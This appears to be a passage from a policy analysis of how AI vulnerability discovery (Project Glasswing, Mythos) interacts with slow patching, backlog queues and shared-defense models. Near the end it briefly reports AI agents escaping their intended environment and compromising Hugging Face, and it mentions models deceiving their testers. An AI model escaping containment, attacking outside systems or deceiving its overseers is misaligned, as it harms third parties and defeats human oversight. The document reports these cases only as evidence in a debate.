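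The count of 37,966 candidates overstates how much protection is missing. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that the model produced, before anyone checked it. Even the real flaws are often less serious than the model rates them. Among the findings for which Garrity could compare Claude's severity ratings with maintainers' ratings, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. A maintainer with little time may reasonably leave a minor flaw for later. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

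### Bruce Schneier's objection

The security expert Bruce Schneier didn't trust the May figures. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he wrote that almost none of the flaws had patches, that something about the data seemed "fishy," and that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

The denial is hard to reconcile with the evidence. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. The British and US governments also found Mythos well ahead in their evaluations.

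The complaint about secrecy is stronger. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws private, but those flaws are the evidence for the bottleneck, so outsiders can't examine that evidence.

Anthropic's partial answer is a public ledger, where it publishes a hash for each listed finding, a short code computed from the full description. When Anthropic later releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the text hasn't changed. But a hash can't show that a flaw is real or serious, and the ledger leaves out what the partners found in their own products. At first the partners had to keep those findings confidential. Anthropic dropped that condition in May, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

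Outsiders who checked the ledger couldn't reconcile it with the dashboard. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026) found 27 fixed flaws in the ledger, although Anthropic had reported 88 public advisories. In November, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from VulnCheck, the security company where Garrity works, counted 217 fixed flaws in the ledger. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported that number as the result of seven months of Glasswing.

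The dashboard's figure at that time was 629. Timing may explain part of the gap, because Anthropic holds back most details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends, but the company hasn't made this easy to verify. Neither VulnCheck's analysis nor the dashboard covers the whole project, because both leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own software (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*).

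Soon after the launch, Schneier warned in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that nobody could tell whether Anthropic's examples were typical without knowing the false alarm rate. By November, outside firms had confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed. But Anthropic chose and engaged those firms, it gave priority to serious findings, and the 94.2 percent includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. According to VulnCheck, however, the developers of curl, the data transfer tool, decided that 19 of 34 published reports they received from Anthropic's new scanning service weren't vulnerabilities.

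### A surge in published vulnerabilities

Public records give a view of Glasswing that doesn't depend on Anthropic. A vulnerability that a company or researcher discloses usually gets an entry in a shared international list called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 4,417 entries in February 2026, 5,649 in April, 9,756 in July and 17,223 in November.

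Some of those entries come from people who report vulnerabilities carelessly, so Epoch AI (2026) looked separately at 21 major software makers and open-source projects. Before the Mythos announcement, this group had never published more than about 490 serious vulnerabilities in a month. It published around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July.

Not all of this can be credited to Mythos. OpenAI started a similar program for trusted partners in May, and Epoch AI notes that more people may have become interested in looking for flaws. Estimating how much access to Mythos added required comparing firms that had it with firms that didn't.

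### Mosk's comparison

Thomas Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, made that comparison with 13 firms that had access (the twelve launch partners and IBM) and 267 Chinese firms that could never get it. Mosk compared how much each group's monthly disclosures changed from the six months before the launch to the six months after. This cancels out lasting differences between the groups, such as size. The method works only if both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same percentage rate without Glasswing. Russian firms were barred too, but the nine that Mosk could add had only ten vulnerabilities between them, and including them did not change the result.

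Relative to the Chinese firms, firms with access increased their disclosures by about 120 percent, or roughly 36 extra vulnerabilities per firm each month. High-impact flaws rose more, to about two and a half times the earlier level. The additional flaws were probably new discoveries, because the median time between reserving an entry on the CVE list and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. Clearing out old reports would have made it longer. Flaws credited to the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 to 32 per firm each month.

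The extra work doesn't seem to have slowed repairs. Mosk measured repair times for flaws reported between October 2025 and June 2026 by the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes researchers' discoveries to software makers. The program records when it reported each flaw and publishes a notice once there is a fix. Compared with other non-Chinese vendors, vendors with access became an estimated 28 percent faster. The 95 percent range runs from 54 percent faster to 13 percent slower, so Mosk can rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. The organizations that package Linux software for users also kept up, shipping fixes in a median of one day.

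The 13 percent limit is less certain than it sounds. Mosk also measured the share of flaws that vendors fixed within 90 days. That share rose by 13 percentage points, but the 95 percent range runs from a fall of 28 points to a rise of 55. Only 28 percent of flaws met the 90-day mark before Glasswing, so this second measure rules out almost nothing. The comparison vendors were probably getting more reports too, and neither measure would show a slowdown that affected all vendors equally. Both measures also leave out flaws that vendors haven't fixed yet.

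### Were the Chinese firms a fair comparison?

Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison for Microsoft or Google, since two makers of home routers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for a large share of the Chinese vulnerabilities. Chinese law also requires firms to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they may share abroad. If the authorities had tightened these rules after April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and Glasswing would have looked more effective than it was. Mosk found no sign of this. Chinese disclosures rose from 157 to 193 a month, and more independent researchers received credit for flaws in Chinese products. The authorities could still have withheld flaws that never reached a public database.

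Mosk therefore also compared the firms that had access with 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe. The table shows both sets of estimates, with 95 percent ranges calculated from Mosk's standard errors. The exploitation rows show the percentage-point change in the share of disclosed flaws that attackers used.

| Change at firms with access | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
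|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities disclosed | +120% (+46% to +228%) | +40% (−5% to +107%) |
| Exploited within one month | −0.9 (−1.8 to −0.1) | −0.6 (−1.7 to +0.4) |
| Exploited within three months | −0.8 (−1.8 to +0.3) | −1.2 (−2.2 to −0.2) |
| Already exploited when published | −0.8 (−1.6 to −0.1) | −0.9 (−1.6 to −0.1) |

The rise in disclosures is much smaller in the second comparison, and the range includes no rise. This is partly because the comparison has to stop in May, before any of the 26 firms could have joined Glasswing, so it covers only the first two months. The rise in those months was also modest when measured against the Chinese firms, with disclosures about 27 and 68 percent above February's relative level, and the largest increases came later. Access probably raised disclosures, but the estimate that they "more than doubled" depends on the Chinese comparison.

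Some of the increase may also have come from weaker models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 to the public in February, and Chinese firms couldn't use that either. When Mosk allowed for a separate jump in February, the effect of Mythos fell from 120 percent to about 63 percent. The lower figure is probably too low, since the launch partners were already using Mythos in March and the February jump includes some of that effect. A version of the analysis that gives more weight to the largest firms attributes most of the increase to Mythos.

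### Fewer exploited flaws, or just more flaws?

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of these firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. The number of exploited vulnerabilities didn't clearly change, so the drop doesn't show that Mythos helped defenders stop most attacks.

Both before and after the launch, the firms disclosed about 6.5 vulnerabilities a month that attackers went on to exploit within three months. If monthly disclosures rise from 340 to 570, the share exploited falls from 1.9 to 1.1 percent, even though attackers exploit just as many. The share of zero-days falls for a similar reason, because companies often learn of a zero-day by detecting an attack, while a flaw that a model finds by reading code has usually not been attacked yet.

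Still, we can't conclude from these data that Mythos failed to prevent attacks. Compared with the large non-Chinese firms, the number of flaws exploited within three months could have fallen by as much as 68 percent or risen by as much as 38 percent. Before April, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used that summer, so any benefit from finding flaws first would take longer to appear. The extra disclosures didn't lead to an obvious wave of attacks on these firms' products. The estimates for the Chinese comparison are especially fragile because attackers exploited only eight Chinese vulnerabilities within three months of publication. Mosk calls the fall in the exploited share suggestive rather than established.

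### Why both findings can be true

Anthropic saw reports pile up at open-source projects, while Mosk found that large vendors kept pace. Microsoft pays engineers to fix its own code and decides when to release patches, and many Glasswing partners also use Mythos to write patches. A volunteer maintainer has to check a stranger's report and then fix the flaw without pay. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker, publicly available model, while open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic reported. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to the companies fixing their own code. Neither group is a random sample, and the flaws may have differed in difficulty, but the gap is probably too large to be explained only by which flaws each group received.

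The two sources also miss different things. Anthropic starts from reports and counts how many have led to a patch. Mosk starts from published vulnerabilities, which usually have a patch already, so flaws stuck in a company's internal queue never enter the data. That queue could be long. Glasswing's roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. At that rate, publishing 10,000 would take about 21 months. The comparison exaggerates the queue, because the other partners publish flaws too, and firms can fix flaws in their own online services without disclosing them. Even so, Mosk accepts that fixing may already be the bottleneck for undisclosed flaws.

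Neither source shows whether anyone installed the patches. Anthropic warns that "patched" on its dashboard doesn't mean users have the fix, and Mosk's data stop when the software maker or Linux distributor ships it. Verizon found that organizations were already falling behind on fixing known exploited vulnerabilities in the year to October 2025. The number of new vulnerabilities published each month then tripled between April and November 2026. Administrators don't have to act on all of them, but they probably have more patches waiting to be installed.

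### What this means for the argument

Premise 2 is that adoption is slow. Glasswing supports it less directly than the headline numbers make it seem, because finding a flaw doesn't provide a working defense without a patch. The queues at Anthropic and at open-source projects come before adoption begins. They show that human work after discovery can limit protection, which is close to the premise, but the evidence that installation is slow still comes mainly from Verizon and Qualys.

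Premise 3 is that more capable AI does little to speed up adoption. Mosk's results don't test whether this is true of installing patches, but they are evidence against the broader claim that stronger models help only with finding flaws. The large vendors disclosed many more vulnerabilities and took no longer to fix the ones reported to them, so they almost certainly completed more fixes each month. They might have used the model to write patches or moved engineers to the work, and we can't tell which from Mosk's data. Either way, if these firms had received Mythos six months later, many of those fixes would probably have come later too.

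Open-source projects fit premise 3 better. Their maintainers patched just over 20 reported flaws a week while new reports kept arriving, so a model that only found more flaws would have done little more to protect their users.

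## When does slow adoption make a delay in AI cheap for defenders?

Suppose a vaccine needs three years of trials, manufacturing and approval after researchers finish the design. If the AI model that would have produced the design arrives a year late, people get the vaccine in four years instead of three and lose a year of protection. They would lose the same year whether the later steps took six months or ten years.

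Unlike the vaccine's fixed lag, a throughput limit can keep a delay in AI from slowing defenders down. If an IT team can install only 100 patches a month and has thousands waiting, a new model that finds more flaws won't increase the number it installs next month. The model could arrive a year late and the team would still install just as many patches, provided that the backlog lasts as long as the delay.

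Even with a fixed adoption lag, the harm from a delay in AI depends on the threat. A later Covid vaccine would have meant more deaths, but for a pandemic that hasn't started, a delay does no harm if the delayed vaccine is still ready before the outbreak.

### A backlog of 600 fixes

Most teams have some backlog and also get new work. For example, a team might have 600 fixes waiting, complete 100 a month, and get 50 new ones a month from existing tools. Its backlog would shrink by 50 a month and last 12 months. A stronger model would find enough flaws to keep the team busy indefinitely, but wouldn't help fix them.

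If the model arrives 6 months late, the team still has 300 fixes waiting and has completed 600, as many as if the model had arrived on time. If the model arrives 18 months late, the backlog runs out after 12 months. For the next 6 months the team has only the 50 new fixes a month to work on, so half its capacity sits idle and it completes 300 fewer fixes.

| Delay | Fixes completed with the delay | Fixes completed without it | Fixes lost |
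|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| 12 months | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 18 months | 1,500 | 1,800 | 300 |
| 24 months | 1,800 | 2,400 | 600 |

In general, let *B* be the backlog, *C* the monthly capacity, *A* the number of new fixes a month from existing tools, and *D* the delay in months. If *A* is less than *C*, the backlog lasts *B*/(*C* − *A*) months, and

fixes lost = (*C* − *A*) × *D* − *B*, or zero if that is negative.

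If *A* is at least as large as *C*, the backlog never runs out and no delay loses any fixes.

A team that loses 300 fixes to an 18-month delay in AI stays 300 fixes behind where it would have been. If it makes 100 fixes a month, everything it does afterward comes three months late. Under a fixed lag, it would all come 18 months late.

The formula assumes that the rates are steady, all fixes are equally valuable, anyone on the team can do any of them, and the stronger model adds discoveries without changing capacity. It also assumes that the model finds enough flaws to keep the team fully busy from then on. If the model raised the number of new fixes only from 50 to 80 a month, the team would eventually clear its backlog with or without the delay. After that, the team's output would depend on how many flaws the model had found, and a 6-month delay could leave the team 180 fixes behind. The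 model might make up much of that shortfall when it arrived, since a flaw stays in the code until someone removes it.

*B* has to be the backlog that would exist without the delayed model. The reports that piled up at open-source projects during Project Glasswing came from Anthropic's models, so they don't show that delaying those models would have done defenders little harm. They are better evidence about the effect of delaying the next model. At the rate maintainers had been patching since May, they would need nearly four years to fix the roughly 4,460 reported flaws that still had no known patch on Anthropic's dashboard in November. Some of those flaws may have unannounced fixes, but the projects with the longest queues could probably wait a year or more for a better discovery tool without running out of reported flaws to fix.

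### Many separate queues

Adding up the work of many teams makes a delay look less harmful than it is. Suppose two teams can each handle 100 fixes a month and each receive 50 new ones, but one has 1,200 fixes waiting and the other has none. Treated as one team, they have enough backlog to stay fully busy for 12 months, so a 12-month delay in AI seems to lose nothing. But the team without a backlog has room for 50 more fixes every month, so it loses 600 over the delay.

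Stucke (2026), in *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, measured queues in the public systems where software projects track their work. At Apache and Mozilla, between 94 and 100 percent of new items joined a queue where work was arriving at least as fast as developers finished it. By the formula, a delay in AI would not reduce the number of fixes in those queues. But the items included ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities. Many of the open items had also been inactive for at least a year, so some of the backlog may be work that nobody intends to do.

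Some overloaded teams also recover. After the queue for Apache's Falcon project began to shrink in 2013, the median time to resolve a critical item fell from 277 days to 71. At Mesos, another Apache project, it fell from 47 days to 15 in 2017. Someone who had assumed those backlogs would last would have underestimated how much a later delay in AI would harm defenders.

Stucke also estimated what share of their own critical items projects at five organizations could handle with a quarter of their capacity. MongoDB's projects could handle all of them. MariaDB's could handle only 14 percent, and borrowing people from other projects didn't help because those projects were full too. Qt's could handle 13 percent alone but 98 percent if people with relevant experience helped on other projects. A delay in finding critical flaws would probably hurt MongoDB more than MariaDB, and the effect on Qt would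 depend on whether managers let people move between projects. These are modeled results from 2,000 items per organization, and Stucke inferred experience from who had worked on earlier items.

### The same number of fixes can give less protection

A stronger model may find flaws that matter more than those already in the queue. Suppose it finds ten very dangerous flaws a month that existing tools miss, and the team always fixes the most dangerous flaws first. Without a delay, the team fixes those ten promptly and postpones ten minor ones. If the model arrives six months late, the team completes just as many fixes, but each dangerous flaw stays open six months longer. The backlog is therefore no reason to think a delay does little harm when the new flaws would go straight to the front of the queue.

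Organizations vary a lot in whether they fix dangerous flaws first. Stucke tested how well an item's priority or severity label predicted whether developers would resolve it quickly. Given one item resolved quickly and one resolved slowly, the label identified the quick one about 50 percent of the time at Apache, no better than chance. It did so 64 percent of the time at Mozilla and 79 percent for security fixes at Red Hat, which sells supported Linux software. In a simulation with the same total capacity, handling severe items first cut the wait for critical ones by 227 days at Apache and 59 days at Mozilla. So organizations that prioritize well gain more from a better discovery tool and lose more if it arrives late.

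Firefox offers a small test of whether the flaws that stronger models find are more dangerous. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Mozilla rated 14 of the 22 vulnerabilities that Claude Opus 4.6 found as high severity, and 180 of the 271 that Mythos Preview found. The share of high-severity flaws was almost the same, at 64 and 66 percent, but the number was about 13 times as large. If that holds elsewhere, a stronger model helps a team a lot if it has run out of serious flaws to fix, but only a little if it already has a long queue of them. Severity ratings are a rough guide, though, because many genuine flaws don't give an attacker anything usable, as Pesoli and colleagues point out.

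The same problem arises in medicine. If a country can run ten vaccine trials a year and one candidate in ten works, it gets one working vaccine a year. A model that raised the success rate to two in ten would double that with no extra trials. Delaying such a model would mean fewer working vaccines even if a long line of candidates were already waiting for trials, because better candidates could take the places of worse ones.

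### What if the model also speeds up the fixing?

The formula gives a very different result if the stronger model raises capacity. Suppose the model would let the team in the earlier example complete 150 fixes a month instead of 100. A 6-month delay would then lose 300 fixes, as many as an 18-month delay loses when the model only finds flaws. In this case the backlog increases the loss from a delay, because it provides plenty of work for the extra capacity.

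A model saves people time at several stages of a fix if it supplies a working demonstration of the flaw and a tested patch, but it takes up more of their time if it produces plausible false reports. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources in April 2026, using an automated system that generated tests, removed duplicates and checked patches. Mozilla's capacity could evidently grow beyond what a few dozen flaws require, though it has far more staff than most open-source projects.

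How much a delay hurts defenders also depends on which step the AI speeds up. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) fitted a model to older data on patches and exploits. They estimated that installing patches five times as fast would cut the peak number of exposed computers by about 25 percent, while writing patches instantly would cut it by only about 13 percent. By these estimates, delaying tools that help install patches would do more harm than delaying tools that write them.

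Teams might also raise capacity without a stronger model. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) used records of more than 4,000 open-source vulnerabilities to simulate a system that learns when to spend more effort on patching. In the simulation, the system cut the average number of open vulnerabilities by over 90 percent without a larger total budget. Real teams can't reassign people as freely, but if they achieved even part of this reduction, their backlogs would run out sooner, and a delay in discovery would then harm them more.

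### How long does a surge of discoveries last?

So far, the stronger model has had an endless supply of flaws to find. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models the supply itself. Each system has a pool of *U* undiscovered flaws. New code adds to the pool, while discovery and the retirement of old code shrink it. Existing tools find a fraction *λ* of the pool each month, a stronger model finds *k* times as many, and a fraction *θ* of the findings are worth fixing. The team therefore receives *θkλU* fixes a month. If it can complete *μ*, its backlog grows whenever

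*θkλU* > *μ*, or equivalently *k* > *μ*/(*θλU*).

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the critical acceleration, the speedup in discovery at which the team starts to fall behind. Suppose the pool holds 2,500 flaws, all worth fixing, and existing tools find 2 percent of them a month. The team gets 50 fixes a month and can complete 100, so the critical acceleration is 2. A model that searches four times as fast would at first produce 200 fixes a month, twice what the team can complete.

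But the pool of undiscovered flaws shrinks as the model searches it, and in the long run nobody can find more flaws than developers introduce. Faghani's long-run condition is that average arrivals must stay below average capacity. Suppose developers introduce 50 new flaws a month and the team starts with no backlog. By these equations, the model's findings fall below the team's capacity of 100 a month after about 14 months. The backlog peaks at about 560 and is gone after roughly three years. A backlog created by one model can mean that delaying the next does defenders little harm, but in this example only for a while. If developers instead introduced more than 100 flaws a month, the backlog would never clear.

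The surge could be large in practice. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, suggests that models could cause a "discovery boom" by uncovering flaws that have built up over years. Lohn and Jackson show why the length of the boom is hard to predict. Automated testing tools that feed a program random inputs find flaws quickly at first and then nearly stop, so the total they find is finite, but groups of human researchers slow down so gradually that there is no mathematical limit on how many flaws they will eventually find. If AI searches more like people do, the backlog could last much longer than in the example.

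In Faghani's model, the people who sort reports also make worse decisions as the load rises beyond what they can handle, so dangerous flaws wait behind minor ones. With the model's sensitivity setting at 1, a load of twice their capacity halves the quality of their decisions and doubles the exposure from each unfixed flaw. In simulations of 260 connected systems, faster discovery led to larger backlogs and more successful attacks. This suggests that a delay could sometimes even help an overloaded team.

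That suggestion is weak evidence. Faghani chose the simulation's numbers rather than measuring them, and in the equations only flaws that defenders have found and not yet fixed create risk. Undiscovered flaws are harmless in the simulation, so finding one can only increase the danger until someone fixes it. In reality, attackers can find flaws that defenders have missed. The simulations support the claim that discoveries beyond a team's capacity don't get fixed promptly, but they can't show that the team would be safer without those discoveries.

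### Faster patching can make discovery the limit

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) includes the danger from undiscovered flaws. New flaws appear at a rate *γ*. Defenders discover each one at a rate *δ*, so it stays hidden from them for an average time of 1/*δ* and then joins a queue for patching. The team can patch at a rate *μ*, but new flaws keep joining the queue, so the effective patching rate is *μ* − *γ*.

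Meanwhile, attackers can find the same flaw. Each active attacker attracts others at a rate *λ* (a different quantity from Faghani's *λ*), and exploits the flaw and leaves at a rate *θ*. The number of attackers therefore tends to grow at a rate *κ* = *λ* − *θ*. The average number of exploits before a flaw is patched is finite only if both *δ* and *μ* − *γ* exceed *κ*.

The chance that defenders still haven't discovered a flaw after a time *t* is *e*^(−*δt*), but by then the number of attackers has grown roughly in proportion to *e*^(*κt*). If *κ* is larger than *δ*, the number of attackers grows faster than that chance shrinks, and a few flaws that stay hidden for a very long time push the average up without limit.

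In their example, doubling the abilities of both sides raises the average number of exploits per flaw from 34 to unlimited. The table adds three intermediate cases, calculated from their formula.

| Change from the baseline | Discovery rate | Effective patching rate | Attacker growth rate | Average exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 34 |
| Defenders discover twice as fast | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 16 |
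| Defenders patch twice as fast | 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 5 |
| Defenders do both | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| Defenders do both and attackers double too | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.55 | No limit |

At the baseline, patching is slower than discovery. When both sides double, patching easily outpaces the attackers, but discovery falls slightly behind them and becomes the limit. Patching even faster wouldn't make the average finite again, but discovering flaws at four times the original rate would bring it down to about 1.4.

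Faster discovery helps in this model even when patching is the slower step, cutting the average from 34 to 16. This is because Cosandal and colleagues assume the team keeps up with new flaws, so there is no lasting backlog. Each flaw must be discovered and then patched, so faster discovery shortens the total time before it is fixed. The model therefore resembles the vaccine with its three-year lag more than the team with 600 fixes waiting. It also shows that better adoption can make a delay in discovery more harmful. Once patching is twice as fast, doubling the discovery rate cuts exploits by more than 80 percent instead of about half.

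The average can't actually be unlimited, because there are only so many computers to attack. It stays finite in a second version of the model, where attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw. The result also depends on which rates are doubled. Cosandal and colleagues double the rates at which attackers arrive and attract others, but not the rate at which each one finishes an exploit and leaves, so attacker growth more than triples. If the rate of finishing and leaving also doubled, the average would be about 7, well below the baseline. The example shows that equal progress on both sides can hurt defenders, but not that it usually does. It also doesn't show whether a delay in frontier AI would slow attackers as much as defenders.

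### Do institutions need to see a capability before they act?

All these calculations assume that organizations prepare at the same pace regardless of what AI can do. But a hospital's board might pay for automatic patching only after AI models have started breaking into hospitals. If organizations prepare for a stronger model only after it arrives, delaying the model by a year also delays the preparation by a year. The delay would then give defenders no extra time to get ready, even if they have a long backlog.

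OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* makes a related argument for releasing increasingly powerful models one after another. It says a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks, and adapt. But it also says that slowing down at critical moments may be important to give society enough time to adapt.

Some evidence suggests that visible AI capability prompts action. Barnett (2023) argues in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, based on timing, that impressive language models were the main cause of that year's US executive order on AI and British AI safety summit. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in 2026 after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers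 share AI models. None of these reactions installed a defense on anyone's network. Cloudflare is a better example, because it responded to AI progress by speeding up its own adoption of a defense, bringing forward its switch to post-quantum encryption by two years.

However, existing models may already have given enough warning for a hospital board to act without waiting for the next one. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes the UK AI Security Institute's May 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview and a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5. The institute found that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could complete on their own was doubling within months. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, later issued its own warning.

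Existing models can also keep improving during a halt in training, because developers can build better systems around them. IAPS notes that weaker models in purpose-built systems have sometimes outperformed stronger ones. Such improvements would continue to produce warnings and keep teams busy. If they raised the number of new fixes needed each month from 50, as in the earlier example, to 80, the backlog of 600 would take 30 months to clear instead of 12.

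Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that defenders have a "narrow window" to secure critical systems with the best models available now, which suggests that there is plenty to do without stronger ones. But he also thinks the need to defend against other AI is the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He expects to need powerful, aligned AI to stop rogue agents in real time and to invent new protective measures. A backlog of ordinary patches can't be used to predict how soon those defenses will be needed. Pachocki still hopes that voluntary slowdowns become common until developers share safety standards.

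More warnings may not help much. *The Lemoine Effect*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that the world has already had several meaningful warning signs, such as models deceiving the researchers who tested them, and that an event shocking enough to change people's minds may never come or may come too late. This weakens the case for relying on stronger models to alert people to the danger, but also the hope that existing models have already done so. Some organizations also know about the danger but lack the money or staff to respond.

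The best evidence would come from comparing when models are released with when organizations hire security staff, approve budgets or turn on automatic updates. If this activity jumps after each release and fades in between, the objection is strong. If it keeps growing through a long gap between releases, the models people have already seen are warning enough. Since April 2026, many organizations have heard about Mythos without being able to use it, so researchers could also check whether hearing about a capability has much effect on its own.

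The evidence so far is mixed. Open-source maintainers patched the flaws Anthropic reported at about the same rate from May to November, despite the publicity, which suggests that a lack of time held them back more than a lack of warning. Large vendors with access to Mythos handled many more flaws without slowing down, but they had both the warning and the tool, so their record doesn't show how much each helped. Verizon's next annual report should cover the first months after the Mythos announcement. The number of fixes that organizations completed will be more informative than the share of flaws they fixed, because a surge in new flaws could lower the share even if the warning had led organizations to complete far more fixes.

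## Which defenses work without wide adoption?

Some defenses protect people only after thousands of organizations have acted, while others work as soon as one company has done its part. The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave a general account of this difference in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), which distinguishes three ways people's separate efforts can combine into protection they all share.

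Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies three models of shared defense to computer systems and explains them with city walls. If the builders all work on one wall, the chance that it holds may depend on the sum of their efforts. If each builder is responsible for one stretch, attackers will climb over the lowest point, so protection depends on the smallest effort, or weakest link. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, protection depends on the largest single effort, or best shot.

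Suppose three builders, each working alone, would raise a wall to 5, 3 and 1 meters because they value safety differently or have different building costs. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by building higher than the lowest stretch, so at best they all build to 1 meter. Under the other two rules, the first builder builds 5 meters and the others build nothing.

With a better tool, the keenest builder would build 8 meters alone. The city would then get 8 meters of protection under the sum and best-shot rules, but still only 1 meter under the weakest-link rule. Giving a stronger AI model to the most capable defenders is a similar change, so its value depends heavily on which rule applies.

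The rules also differ in how easily people can leave the work to others. Hirshleifer found that the shortfall in protection tends to be worst under best shot, where everyone can wait for someone else to act, and mildest under weakest link, where anyone who slacks lowers the protection for all, including themselves. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly confirmed this pattern. Although best-shot defenses need little adoption, it may therefore be hard to find anyone to provide them. Varian adds that when effort is more burdensome for some members than for others, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds effort very burdensome.

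### Two hundred machines

A company network is often a weakest-link system, because an attacker who gets into one computer can try to move on to the rest. Suppose a network has 200 machines, each with an independent 99 percent chance of having a certain patch. The chance that all 200 have it is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent, so the chance that at least one lacks it is about 87 percent.

| Chance that each machine has the patch | Average number of open machines | Chance that at least one is open |
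|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | almost 100% |
| 99% | 2 | 87% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 2% |

Raising the share of protected machines from 90 to 99 percent takes a lot of work and cuts the number of vulnerable machines by nine tenths, but an attacker who needs only one will usually still find it.

The example overstates the risk for many real networks, where unpatched machines tend to cluster. If the 200 machines came in ten groups of 20, and each group had a 99 percent chance of being patched as a whole, the chance of at least one unpatched machine would be only about 10 percent. A company can also separate its machines so that a break-in on one doesn't spread.

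Between organizations, the benefits of patching usually add up. In the August 2026 attack on print-management servers, a school that had installed the patches was protected from those two exploits even if the school next door hadn't. Each additional school that patches leaves roughly one fewer possible victim, so partial adoption helps much more across a country than inside a single network.

### Fixing a flaw once for everyone

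When developers remove a flaw before release, as Google did with the bug in SQLite, nobody has to install a patch. Anthropic expects models as capable as Mythos to let developers build much more secure software this way. Only the people who write the code have to adopt this defense, but it doesn't fix flaws they released years ago.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that ordinary behavior, such as visiting a web page, could trigger most of the 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found for Firefox 150, released in April 2026. One bug it describes from this work was 15 years old, and another was 20. Every user's copy of Firefox needed an update to get the fixes.

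Mozilla made 423 security fixes in April, compared with about 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla attributes the increase to its own improved methods as well as better models. About 37 of the April fixes came from running models other than Mythos in the same system, so Mozilla would probably have found some of the 271 bugs without Mythos.

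Firefox normally downloads updates automatically and installs them when the user restarts the browser. In 2009, about 85 percent of Firefox users had the newest version three weeks after its release, according to Google's server logs, compared with about a quarter of Opera users, who had to reinstall their browser to update it. Firefox has since made its updates less intrusive, so they may well spread faster now. Even the 2009 pace was much faster than Verizon's 43-day median for organizations.

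Mozilla also plans for people who update late. It restricts access to the details of fixed security bugs until most users have the new version, according to its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026). It ordinarily waits several months, which suggests that the slowest users take much longer than three weeks to update.

Some Firefox users never get the update. PC Gamer's *6 million more people are using Firefox because of new EU rules* reports that Mozilla ended support for Windows 7, 8 and 8.1 in February, two months before Firefox 150. *A Browser's Perspective* (Mansfeld and Inden, 2026) puts Firefox's audience at about 200 million people a month, with about 6 percent on versions of Windows older than 10. If that percentage applies to the whole audience, about 12 million people probably still have the oldest bugs in their browsers.

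Automatic updating needs little new adoption because users accepted the arrangement long ago, and one company can now decide for nearly all of them. It isn't strictly a best-shot defense, since each copy of Firefox protects only the person using it. Fixes can take longer to reach the billions of devices that use wolfSSL, an encryption library. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found a way to forge certificates through a flaw in the library, which would let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The library's developers have fixed the flaw, but the fix still has to go through the makers of routers, industrial equipment and other products that contain wolfSSL, so many devices may go without it for years.

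Cloud services need the least adoption, because when a provider fixes a bug on its own servers, its customers benefit without doing anything. Cloudflare, for example, used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical in severity. Customers still have to maintain their own software and settings, and a provider's mistake can also reach all of them at once, as it did when CrowdStrike sent out its faulty file.

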